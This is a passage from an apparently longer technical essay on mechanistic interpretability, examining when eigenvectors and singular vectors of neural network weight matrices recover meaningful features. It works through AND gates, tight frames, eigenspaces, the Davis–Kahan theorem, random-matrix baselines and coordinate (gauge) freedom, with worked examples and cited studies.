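Q(a + b) = ½(a + b)
Q(a − b) = −½(a − b)

so the unit eigenvectors are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. In terms of the amounts p = a·x and q = b·x, this is the school identity

pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)²

The table below shows how the two eigenvectors produce the gate.

| p | q | From a + b | From a − b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
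| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvectors do not interact with each other, but each contains half of an interaction between features. When only one feature is present, both eigenvectors are active, but their contributions cancel and the output is zero. If p = 2 and q = 0, then a + b contributes 1, the same as when both features are present and the gate is on. Someone who collected the inputs with the largest values for a + b would find strong examples of a alone, strong examples of b alone, and examples of both together. They could reasonably call the eigenvector polysemantic, even though the features themselves are orthogonal.

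A single hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes this kind of product. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) note in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that the symmetric matrix of such a product has rank at most two and splits into a signed sum of two squares. If the unit's directions w and v have length one and cosine c, the eigenvectors are w + v and w − v, with eigenvalues ½(1 + c) and −½(1 − c). We found the same two eigenvectors for wwᵀ + vvᵀ. A layer that adds two features and a layer that requires both can therefore have identical eigenvectors, and a reader has to check the sign of the smaller eigenvalue to tell them apart.

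Dropping orthogonality doesn't fix this by itself. For any nonzero number k,

pq = ¼(kp + q/k)² − ¼(kp − q/k)²

and these are all the ways to write the product with two squares. The eigenvectors are the case k = 1. As k grows, both directions approach a, but neither ever equals it, and the strengths grow and nearly cancel. What would make the gate readable is a different kind of piece, a product of two directions in place of a square. If one suspects that a positive and a negative eigenvector belong to a gate, factoring the difference of squares gives p and q back, up to their scale.

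### A circuit for "not good"

Pearce and colleagues found a pattern like this in a language model trained on simple children's stories, a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers, then used the weights to calculate how pairs of input features combine to produce an output feature. One circuit, which they picked by hand as a clear example, computes two output features that fire on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One feature raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other raises the probability of negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". The two features write in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.975.

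They focused on one of the pair, which they call the not-good feature. Input features that promote negative words have strong positive interactions with input features for negation, and both kinds have almost no effect on their own. The feature therefore works only when both are present, turning the push towards negative words into a push towards positive ones. An input feature for positive sentiment also interacts with negation, but with the opposite sign. In *Weight-based interpretability*, a short summary of the work, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues describe the circuit as an AND between sentiment and negation.

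The eigenvalues fit this description well. Two stand out from the rest, at 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pair of equal size and opposite sign that a pure AND gate between perpendicular directions would give. By the formula for a single product, a hidden unit that computed 1.28(w·x)(v·x), with w and v at a cosine of about −0.03, would have the same two eigenvalues. Judging by its leading eigenvalues, the circuit looks like one multiplication of two nearly perpendicular directions.

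The output calculated from these two eigenvectors alone has a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the not-good feature, and of 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. These correlations are high for only two directions out of 512, but a fair amount of the feature's variation still depends on the other eigenvectors and on the output autoencoder, which determines when the feature counts as active.

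To interpret the eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues plotted the known input features by their cosine similarity to each one. In the AND gate above, a has equal components along a + b and a − b, so it appears on one diagonal of the plot, and b appears on the other. The circuit's features have this layout, with one cluster for sentiment and another for negation. As a check, they plotted two directions that did not come from the dictionary: the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good", and the layer's input when the text is only the word "not". Both coincided with the expected clusters.

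Without those labelled points, the eigenvectors would have been hard to read. Up to an arbitrary overall sign, the positive one is roughly "negative sentiment plus negation" and the negative one is roughly "negative sentiment minus negation". Neither is a concept anyone would think to look for. The interpretation therefore relied on labels from the autoencoders as well as on the weights. Once the features are known, the table of their pairwise interactions shows the AND gate without the eigenvectors, since the entries are large between the two groups and negligible for each feature with itself.

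The eigenvectors simplify the description by showing that many separate interactions between sentiment and negation features are mostly one operation in a two-dimensional plane. According to the summary, this may partly resolve "feature splitting", in which a dictionary breaks one feature into several close variants. Mixing is an advantage here because five nearly identical sentiment features don't need separate explanations.

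### Reading the plane instead of the axes

The circuit is a reason to use the leading eigenvectors to locate a small subspace, and to look for meaningful directions inside it by other means. Neuroscientists have worked this way for some time. *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations* (Kaardal, Theunissen and Sharpee, 2017) models how neurons in the zebra finch's auditory forebrain respond to sound. In the model, the chance that a neuron fires depends on a quadratic function of the sound, and a symmetric matrix J holds the coefficients of the pairwise terms. The eigenvectors of J with nonzero eigenvalues span the part of the sound that affects whether the neuron fires.

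When they tested the method on simulated neurons with four known components, they measured how well the recovered directions spanned the right subspace, not whether each direction matched a component. With little noise, the overlap was 0.93 out of 1. For the real neurons, they then applied a functional basis transformation, which looks for combinations of the recovered components that fit the neuron's responses as a logical AND or a logical OR. The AND version fitted better for 48 of the 50 neurons. The choice of directions within the subspace thus came from the recorded responses and a guess about the kind of logic involved, not from diagonalising J.

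Dooms and colleagues found a similar gap between subspaces and directions in artificial networks. They trained bilinear autoencoders, whose dictionary entries are quadratic forms with their own eigenvectors, on activations from the language model Qwen 3.5. When two autoencoders differed only in how strongly training rewarded sparsity, their individual entries agreed only 15–50%, but the spaces spanned by their dictionaries agreed more than 90% for similar settings. The entries are learned from data and are not eigenvectors of a weight matrix, so this result is only an analogy. Their plots of activations along the top three eigenvectors of a single entry are closer to the two-feature example. These plots often show several non-orthogonal directions sharing one entry, such as an entry that responds to years. They show where real inputs fall, which need not be along the eigenvector axes.

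### When the eigenvectors are the features

It would be unfair to conclude that eigenvectors always mix features. Suppose the feature directions d₁, d₂, … are perpendicular and have length one, their strengths s₁, s₂, … all differ, and no two of them interact. Then

Q = s₁d₁d₁ᵀ + s₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …

and multiplying by d₁ gives Qd₁ = s₁d₁, because the other terms vanish. Every feature is an eigenvector, its strength is the eigenvalue, and since the eigenvalues differ there are no other eigenvectors to confuse it with (apart from a change of sign or length). We recover the features exactly, without any data. In this case the requirement of orthogonality picks the right member of the family of exact splits.

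A small overlap or interaction between features shifts the eigenvectors only a little if the features' strengths are far enough apart. If two features have strengths s and t, with s well above t, and a small overlap c, the leading eigenvector tilts away from the stronger feature by roughly ct/(s − t) radians. With strengths 3 and 1 and an overlap of 0.1, the tilt is about 2.8°, and the other eigenvector is less than 9° from the weaker feature. Most people would call that a match. But with strengths 1.1 and 1, the same overlap tilts the leading eigenvector by about 29°.

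An interaction between perpendicular features has a similar effect. If the output is sp² + tq² + 2mpq, the eigenvectors tilt away from the features by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2m/(s − t). With s = 3, t = 1 and m = 0.1, the tilt is about 2.9°, so a weak interaction barely changes the eigenvectors when the features have strong and different effects of their own. In an AND gate, s and t are both zero, and the tilt is 45° however small m is. The sentiment and negation features in the not-good circuit are close to this case because they have almost no effect on their own.

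## What happens when features outnumber dimensions or eigenvalues nearly tie?

A symmetric matrix with d rows has at most d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. The previous examples had two features in two dimensions, so there were enough eigenvectors for both features. If an output depends on more than d features, there are too few eigenvectors for each feature to have its own, however the features are arranged. For example, if 2,000 features contribute to one output of a layer with 512 dimensions, at least 1,488 of them have no eigenvector of their own.

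This limit applies to each matrix separately. A bilinear digit classifier has one interaction matrix for each of the ten digits, so with 512 dimensions it has 5,120 eigenvectors in total. The layer as a whole could therefore use many more than 512 features, as long as no single output combines more than 512 of them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Take five unit vectors in a plane, 72° apart, so that their tips form a regular pentagon:

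(1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59), (0.31, −0.95)

Suppose an output adds up the squares of how strongly each of these features is present. Its interaction matrix is the sum of five rank-one pieces, one per feature. The top left entry is the sum of the squared first coordinates:

1 + 0.095 + 0.655 + 0.655 + 0.095 = 2.5

The squared second coordinates also add up to 2.5, and the off-diagonal terms cancel, so the sum is

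(5/2)[1 0; 0 1]

The output is 5/2 times the squared length of the input, so every direction in the plane, including each of the five features, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5/2. Any two perpendicular directions give a valid eigendecomposition. No two of the features are perpendicular, so at most one of them can appear in any eigendecomposition. Three features 120° apart, each with strength 5/3, would produce the same matrix, and so would two perpendicular features, each with strength 5/2.

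Mathematicians call a set of vectors a tight frame if its pieces add up to a multiple of the identity in this way. We might expect tight frames to be rare coincidences, but there is a reason for networks to approach them. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the sum always add up to n. The squared eigenvalues add up to the total of all the squared dot products between the vectors, including each vector with itself. That total is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal, and it is then n²/d. Subtracting n for the products of vectors with themselves gives the smallest possible total overlap:

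n(n − d)/d

For the pentagon this is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Shi and colleagues present the formula as a lower bound on interference between features, and only tight frames reach it. So a network that packs equally important features with as little total overlap as possible has equal eigenvalues, which leave the eigenvectors arbitrary.

Real networks would not reach the bound exactly, but the eigenvectors are hardly more informative when a network comes close. If we make the first feature of the pentagon 10% stronger, the matrix becomes [2.6 0; 0 2.5], and its leading eigenvector points exactly along that feature. If we strengthen the second feature instead, it points along that one, 72° away. The five features are almost the same in both cases, and the leading eigenvector only indicates which of them is slightly stronger.

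### The case for eigenspaces

Ivanov and colleagues are more optimistic about ties. They argue that the right objects to study are eigenspaces, meaning subspaces whose vectors all share an eigenvalue. Their main example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a horizontal plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the vertical axis:

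rock = (½, √3/2, 0)
paper = (½, −√3/2, 0)
scissors = (−1, 0, 0)
heads = (0, 0, 1)
tails = (0, 0, −1)

If these are the columns of W, then the matrix WWᵀ, which they call the frame operator, is

[3/2 0 0; 0 3/2 0; 0 0 2]

The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the vertical axis, where one eigenvector covers both coin features because its sign has no meaning. The eigenvalue 3/2 belongs to the whole horizontal plane. A computer might return the two horizontal coordinate axes as eigenvectors, and a reader might label them "scissors" and "rock versus paper". Rotating this pair by 60° gives another valid pair, which the reader would label "rock" and "paper versus scissors".

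But both pairs span the same plane, which contains the three hand-game features and neither of the coin features. So the eigenspaces recover the two groups, even though the eigenvectors don't recover the individual features. A sparse autoencoder would ideally find the five directions, but its dictionary would list them separately, without indicating which belong together. Ivanov and colleagues think this loses something important, because features may share a subspace for a reason. The days of the week, for instance, may share one because a model needs to represent their order.

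The eigenvalues also show how crowded each eigenspace is. An eigenvalue times the dimension of its eigenspace equals the total squared length of the features in it. If every feature has length one, the horizontal plane contains 3/2 × 2 = 3 features and the vertical axis contains 2 × 1 = 2. The same calculation gives five features for the pentagon.

The arrangement of features within an eigenspace is harder to recover. For two perpendicular pairs of unit vectors in a plane, the outer products always sum to twice the identity, whatever the angle between the pairs. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame determines the shape only when there is one more feature than dimensions, as in the triangle.

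More seriously, the grouping depends on the groups having different eigenvalues. If the coin features each had a squared length of 3/4, the vertical eigenvalue would also be 3/2, and the frame operator would be 3/2 times the identity. Heads and tails would still be perpendicular to rock, paper and scissors, but all five would share a single eigenspace, so the groups would not be visible. Eigenspaces sort features by how crowded their part of the space is, which in this example happens to match sorting them by meaning.

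### When features fit inside eigenspaces

Features need not fit neatly into eigenspaces at all. The two features 60° apart in the previous section were each spread over two. Ivanov and colleagues prove a condition under which this cannot happen, using a quantity that measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. For a feature with vector wᵢ, this fractional dimensionality is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / [(wᵢ·w₁)² + (wᵢ·w₂)² + …]

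where the sum includes wᵢ itself. It equals 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all the others, ⅔ for rock, paper and scissors, and ½ for heads and tails. The total over all features can never exceed the rank of W. In the game example, 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3, so the total reaches the limit.

According to the theorem, whenever the total fractional dimensionality reaches its maximum, every feature lies entirely inside one eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. Shi and colleagues point out that Scherlis and colleagues had already found in 2022 that features form tight frames in perpendicular blocks under this condition. The two features at 60° have a fractional dimensionality of 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the eigenvectors mix them.

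To see whether trained networks meet the condition, Ivanov and colleagues used the 2022 toy model from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list with a ReLU layer. Ivanov's group trained it 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, varying the number of hidden dimensions from 16 to 512 and the sparsity of the features from 0 to 0.99. The total stayed close to the number of hidden dimensions throughout. At high sparsity, however, a few features spread over many eigenspaces, which is a drawback because superposition relies on sparse features.

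It is unclear how far this extends to language models. Ivanov and colleagues checked the condition only in toy models, where the columns of W are the features by construction. In a language model, the columns of a weight matrix correspond to neurons or coordinates, and nobody knows the features in advance. The arrangement also depends on the data. In toy models described by Shi and colleagues, correlated features form clusters and cycles. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect that a network under strong pressure to save space will have meaningful eigenspaces and arbitrary eigenvectors within them.

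### Near-ties and the Davis–Kahan theorem

Exact ties are unlikely among a trained network's nonzero eigenvalues, but near-ties cause almost the same difficulty. If two eigenvalues differ by g, and we rebuild the matrix with the same eigenvalues but rotate those two eigenvectors by an angle t, the output for a unit input changes by at most g sin t. With g = 0.01, no rotation changes that output by more than 0.01.

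The reverse is also true: a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the eigenvectors a long way. The matrix [1 0; 0 1.01] has its eigenvectors along the coordinate axes. If we add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries, we get

[1 0.01; 0.01 1.01]

The eigenvectors turn by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2, so θ is about 32°. The eigenvalues change only slightly, from 1 and 1.01 to about 0.994 and 1.016.

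The Davis–Kahan theorem, published in 1970, limits how far an eigenvector can turn. For a single eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, it states that

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ

Here E is the disturbance added to the matrix, and ‖E‖ is the most it can stretch a unit vector. The gap δ is the distance from the original eigenvalue to the nearest of the disturbed matrix's other eigenvalues. In the example, ‖E‖ is 0.01 and δ is 1.01 − 0.994 ≈ 0.016, so θ is at most about 38°. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) suggests thinking of ‖E‖ as the amount of noise and the gap as the strength of the signal.

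Because δ depends on the disturbed matrix, we can't calculate it from the original alone. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) proves a version that replaces δ with the gap g between the original eigenvalues and adds a factor of two: sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g. The table shows this bound for the same off-diagonal disturbance of 0.01 with different gaps.

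| Gap between eigenvalues | Actual rotation | Largest rotation the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 11.5° |
| 0.01 | 31.7° | any |
| 0.001 | 43.6° | any |

In the last two rows the bound on the sine is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

We know a network's weights exactly and can compute their eigenvectors to high precision. Disturbances still matter because we usually hope the eigenvectors reflect something about what the network learned, which should survive a few more training steps or a slight change in the data. Another feature can act as a disturbance too. The tilt that a small overlap produced in the previous section, roughly ct/(s − t), is also the size of a disturbance divided by a gap between strengths.

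The worst-case bound may be too pessimistic for some of these changes. In *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, Tran and Vu (2025) note that the classical bound is sharp, but prove a better one for disturbances that are not strongly correlated with the matrix. Rounding the weights to fewer digits probably meets this condition, but further training may not, because its updates depend on the current weights.

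Subspaces are much more stable than the vectors inside them. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1.01 and 3, and the disturbance again has size 0.01. The eigenvectors for 1 and 1.01 could turn by 32° within their plane. But the version of the theorem for subspaces uses the gap between 1.01 and 3, and it limits the tilt of the plane to about 0.8°. This supports the argument for eigenspaces and extends it to groups of eigenvalues that are close but not equal. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for singular vectors, where the relevant gap is between squared singular values.

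### Is this what happens in GPT-2?

Researchers inspected the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's weight matrices and judged many of them readable. Near-ties came up in an online discussion of this work. On the original plot, nearly all the singular values of an attention head's value-output matrix seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. One participant pointed out that the singular vectors would then be badly determined, and that a little noise would mix them together.

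One of the researchers agreed with the principle but thought the plot was misleading. The head has only 64 internal dimensions, so the matrix has rank 64 and all its other singular values are zero. On a logarithmic scale, the drop to zero was so large that it made the first 64 values look flat. A new plot of only those values showed a roughly exponential decay to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbours. He therefore doubted that near-ties were the main cause of what they had seen.

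The reply is convincing for the largest singular values but less so for the smallest, because the stability of singular vectors depends on the absolute gaps between the values, not the proportional ones. Suppose the values fall from 10 to 0.6 in 63 equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Each value is then about 4% smaller than the one before, so the gap is about 0.4 at the top and less than 0.03 at the bottom. A disturbance of 0.01 would barely affect the first few singular vectors but could turn the last few by many degrees.

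### What a random matrix looks like

The eigenvalues of a large matrix cannot all be far apart. If 512 eigenvalues lie between −2 and 2, the average gap between neighbours is less than 0.008. To judge which eigenvectors might mean something, it helps to compare the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues or singular values) with the one we would expect if the network had learned nothing.

Random matrix theory provides this baseline. Suppose the entries of a matrix with m rows and n columns are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and m is no larger than n. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that nearly all its singular values lie between

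σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n))

and it also gives their distribution within this range, known as the bulk. A matrix with 1,024 rows, 4,096 columns and a standard deviation of 0.02 has σ√n = 1.28 and √(m/n) = ½, so its bulk runs from 0.64 to 1.92. The 1,024 singular values in that range are about 0.001 apart on average.

Networks usually start with random weights, so this is roughly what their matrices look like before training, as *SETOL* (2025) explains. The strongest singular vector of such a matrix would be about three times as strong as the weakest, but it would still be meaningless. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) adds that singular vectors from a random bulk are spread over many coordinates, so they would look like noise.

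Singular values above the bulk are more promising because they are often well separated from their neighbours and unlikely to arise by chance. But a real pattern can be too weak to produce an outlier. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the threshold, which Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered. Suppose we estimate the covariance of noisy data with a quarter as many variables as samples, and every direction has variance σ² except one, which carries a signal. The noise eigenvalues range from 0.25σ² to 2.25σ², and the signal's eigenvalue separates from them only if the true variance in its direction exceeds 1.5σ². Training could similarly add a weak component to a weight matrix without producing an outlier.

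Matrices in the same network can differ greatly in how random they look. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) compares two projection matrices from one trained vision transformer. In one, 99.73% of the spectrum falls in the bulk and the Marchenko–Pastur law fits closely, while in the other 73% does and the fit is poor. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats squared singular values above the upper edge as learned signal, but warns that this cutoff is only approximate for trained weights, because their entries are not independent Gaussian numbers and their spectra may have heavy tails, meaning more very large values than the law predicts.

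### Small singular values

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison with language models. It examines weight matrices in Bert, Pythia and Llama, transformers with roughly 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The query matrices had many singular values above the bulk. The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, were much closer to the prediction for a random matrix. Several matrices in the MLP layers had singular values both above and below the bulk.

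They then tested whether these departures were related to the data. For each layer, they compared the input singular vectors of the weights with the eigenvectors of the covariance of the incoming activations. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum had dot products above 0.5 with one of the covariance eigenvectors, which is high in 768 dimensions. Singular vectors in the bulk matched much less closely. This suggests that singular vectors outside the bulk are related to patterns in the network's activations, although a direction of high variance need not be a feature a person would recognise.

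In another test, they removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of one type in Pythia and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth hurt prediction the most. For the MLP matrices, though, removing the smallest tenth hurt it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

A small singular value can matter if the inputs are large in its direction. A value of 0.5 with an input of 20 produces more output than a value of 5 with an input of 1. Staats and colleagues also point out that rectangular matrices start training with all their singular values well above zero. A value has to shrink to get below the bulk, which reduces the influence of its direction relative to the others. In Pythia's MLP matrices, the smallest singular vectors began to match the activations only late in training.

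The effect was stronger after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the smallest singular values after fine-tuning, but hardly changed when they removed them beforehand. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

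So anyone who reads singular vectors from the largest down and stops when they turn to noise could miss something important among the smallest. This may not apply to interaction matrices. For a symmetric random matrix, the corresponding law puts the bulk on both sides of zero, so the eigenvalues closest to zero are in the middle of the bulk, not at an edge.

The part of a matrix that looks random may also be useful to the network. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues describe an image classifier whose first two layers they froze at their random starting weights while training the rest. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when they trained all the layers. In both networks, they then set singular values in the first two layers to zero until they had removed 80% of the total. The fully trained network kept an accuracy of about 50%, but the network with frozen layers dropped to random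 guessing because its later layers had learned to depend on small details of the two random matrices.

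## What do the weights alone fail to determine?

The weights of a bilinear layer determine its output for every possible input, but not which inputs actually occur. Whether an eigenvector represents one feature or several can depend on which inputs occur. The weights also don't determine which coordinates we should use for the layer's input, and the eigenvectors depend on that choice even though the output doesn't.

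### Features that never occur together

Take two features with perpendicular directions a and b of length one, and write p = a·x and q = b·x for how strongly each is present. Compare these two outputs:

(a·x)² + (b·x)² = p² + q²
((a + b)·x)² = p² + 2pq + q²

The two outputs differ only by 2pq. If the features never occur on the same input, at least one of p and q is zero on every input, so the outputs agree on all the data and training can't distinguish between the two versions. The second version's only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along a + b, so it combines the two features even if they are unrelated.

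On an input with p = q = 1, the first version would output 2 and the second 4. The weights determine these outputs, but the difference doesn't affect the network's behaviour if no such input exists. Someone with only the weights might reasonably conclude that the eigenvector detects a and b together, when its function is to detect either one.

Many versions lie in between, because the output p² + q² + 2mpq is correct on the same data for every number m. When the features have equal strengths, as in the earlier examples, no value of m singles out a and b as the eigenvectors. If their strengths are 3 and 1, setting m = 1 tilts the eigenvectors 22.5° away from the features.

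Merging the features also takes one hidden unit instead of two, and weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights) favours it. If the penalty covers the output weights as well as W and V, its smallest possible value in this example is about 4.8 for one merged unit and 6 for two separate ones.

In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. They imagine a dataset in which each handwritten digit occupies only one quadrant of the image, and they expect that single eigenvectors would then contain features for all four quadrants. To see why, let r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the patterns that a classifier looks for in the four quadrants. Three quadrants of every image are blank, so three of the four dot products are zero, and

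((r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)·x)² = (r₁·x)² + (r₂·x)² + (r₃·x)² + (r₄·x)²

One eigenvector can replace four eigenvectors. Plotted as an image, it would show four strokes in four places, which no image in the dataset does. The strokes could differ, such as the top of a 5 and its lower curve. The algebra allows this merging but doesn't require it, and nobody in the group trained such a classifier to see whether it happens.

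They expect language to make the problem worse because its inputs are sparse, which they attribute to vocabulary size and attention. Each position in a text holds only one token, so in their small language model, which had a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, about 8.4 million pairs of tokens could never both be the current token. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, but often from only a few of them.

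Two features can be merged even if they sometimes occur together. Suppose two independent features are each present, with strength 1, on half of all inputs. They coincide on a quarter of inputs, where merging them makes the output too large by 2, so the mean squared error is 1. If each is present on only 1% of inputs, they coincide once in 10,000 inputs and the error falls to 0.0004. Training then puts little pressure on the weights to separate them. Some eigenvectors in language models respond to unrelated contexts, but that alone doesn't prove that rare co-occurrence is the cause.

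Co-occurrence leaves traces in the weights. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks ideally represent correlated features at right angles, and put them close together when there isn't enough room. Features that tend to exclude each other are more likely to interfere, especially with a negative dot product. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that networks trained to compress lists of the words in internet texts arrange features by how often they occur together, so that the overlap helps instead of adding noise. This arrangement is more common with weight decay. A negative dot product between two features is therefore a hint that they rarely occur together, but we need to know the features first. We can't get this hint from the angles between eigenvectors, because eigenvectors are all perpendicular to one another.

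The data also affect how eigenvectors combine. In one of the digit classifiers, the three inputs that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have and 1s don't, so Pearce's group expects the two contributions to cancel on 4s.

### Opposite patterns in one eigenvector

An eigenvector's contribution λ(v·x)² is the same for x = v and x = −v. Two images with no negative pixels can't be exact negatives of each other, but they can often produce the same contribution by matching opposite parts of an eigenvector, because most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. If p measures how well the input matches the positive part and n how well it matches the negative part, then v·x = p − n. With λ = 1, the contribution is as follows.

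| Match to positive part, p | Match to negative part, n | Contribution, (p − n)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This matches the truth table of an exclusive or (XOR), because the eigenvector responds to either pattern alone but not to both together. The match is exact only for these values, since p = 3 and n = 1 would give 4.

So a − b can merge two features that never coincide just as well as a + b can. In the thought experiment with quadrants, each stroke could have either sign, so eight different eigenvectors would work equally well, counting an eigenvector and its negative as one.

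This isn't always a defect. In classifiers trained on pictures of clothing, Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. An edge detector can have a positive stripe next to a negative one. It responds when either stripe is bright and the other is dark, but not when both are bright.

Pearce's group also tested a case where the correct answer was known. Stephen Casper had set a public challenge to work out how an image classifier assigned its labels. The label was "true" if an image closely resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce's group trained a bilinear classifier on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. The positive part of its eigenvector matched the handwritten 1 and the negative part matched the photographic negative, so a single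 eigenvector was enough to solve the task.

Here the task required the merging. But if the dataset had contained no reversed images, the same eigenvector would have been a plain detector for that 1, and its picture would have looked the same.

Biases can remove the ambiguity. If a constant c is added inside the square, the contribution becomes

λ(v·x + c)² = λ(v·x)² + 2λc(v·x) + λc²

and the middle term changes sign with x. With λ = c = 1, an input along v gives 4 and an input along −v gives 0. The classifier for Casper's challenge did have biases, which helped it to set a threshold, but most of the group's other models had none.

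### Changing the coordinates

Suppose we write the input to a bilinear layer as x = Dy, where D is any invertible matrix. If the previous layer produced y instead of x, and we replaced W and V with WD and VD, the network would compute the same function. In the digit classifiers, the previous layer is a single matrix applied to the pixels, so we can make it produce y by multiplying that matrix by the inverse of D. Physicists call this a gauge freedom, and some machine learning researchers also use the term.

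The interaction matrix changes, because

xᵀQx = yᵀ(DᵀQD)y

If D is a rotation, the eigenvectors simply rotate along with everything else. Other choices of D give different eigenvectors. For example, with Q = [2 2; 2 −1] and D = [2 0; 0 1],

DᵀQD = [8 4; 4 −1]

The eigenvalues change from 3 and −2 to about 9.5 and −2.5. Translated back into the original coordinates, the first new eigenvector measures the input along a line 37° from the x₁ axis instead of 27°, and the two eigenvectors' lines are about 64° apart. The new eigenvectors still split the same output exactly into two squares, but the squares are different.

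One eigenvalue is still positive and the other still negative. James Joseph Sylvester proved in 1852 that for any invertible D, the matrices Q and DᵀQD have the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, a result called Sylvester's law of inertia. The law holds because the number of positive eigenvalues equals the largest dimension of a subspace in which xᵀQx is positive for every nonzero x. This dimension doesn't depend on lengths or angles, so changing coordinates can't affect it.

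The sizes of the eigenvalues, unlike their signs, depend on the coordinates. We can always choose D so that every nonzero eigenvalue becomes 1 or −1. Eigenvectors are usually sorted by eigenvalue and the largest read first, so this order also depends on the coordinates. An AND gate between two features will have one positive and one negative eigenvalue in any coordinates, but they need not be the same size.

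This freedom can also make mixed features separate. In the matrix 3aaᵀ + bbᵀ, with a and b 60° apart, the eigenvectors missed the features by about 10° and 40°. If a = (1, 0) and b = (½, √3/2), we can choose

D = [1 0; −0.58 1.15]

Each column of D has a dot product of 1 with one feature and 0 with the other. As a result, y₁ = a·x and y₂ = b·x, and the output 3(a·x)² + (b·x)² becomes 3y₁² + y₂². In matrix form,

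DᵀQD = [3 0; 0 1]

The eigenvectors are now the coordinate axes, and they measure exactly the two features.

The same construction works for any exact split into squares, as long as none of the directions is a linear combination of the others. Each such split is an eigendecomposition in some set of coordinates. Computing eigenvectors with the usual dot product gives one of these splits, and using a different inner product (a generalization of the dot product) would give another.

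We had to know a and b to find D, so this is not a method for discovering features. The new coordinates also don't remove the overlap. They make the directions along which the layer measures its input perpendicular, but they move the inputs closer together. An input equal to a becomes (1, ½) and an input equal to b becomes (½, 1), which are only about 37° apart, compared with 60° before.

Anyone who plots the eigenvectors of a digit classifier must choose the space in which to compute them. Pearce's group computes the eigenvectors of a matrix Q in the space between the first matrix, E, and the bilinear layer, then uses E to turn them into images. One could instead compute the eigenvectors of EᵀQE, which has a row and a column for each pixel. Those images would be perpendicular to one another, while the group's images generally aren't. Both sets reproduce the classifier's scores exactly.

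### How much the coordinates can matter

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures the effect on activations. Cain trained a small multilayer perceptron to classify digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the final classifier's weights by the inverse. All the predictions stayed the same, as the algebra requires, but the cosine similarity between the activations for two images changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on colour photographs, the average change was 0.05.

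Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each image by cosine similarity, before and after the change. The average overlap between the two lists was about 0.72 in both networks, and he concludes that about 28% of the neighbours changed. That figure is an upper limit, and the true share could be as low as 16%, because his measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists.

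The effect depends on how unevenly the matrix stretches the space. When it stretched every direction equally, the similarities stayed the same. When it stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, more than a third of the images in the second experiment had a different nearest neighbour.

Cain inserted these matrices by hand into small trained networks and didn't compute eigenvectors of any weights. His experiments show that a network's function doesn't determine the angles between its activations, but they don't show that training makes those angles random.

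### What architecture and training favour

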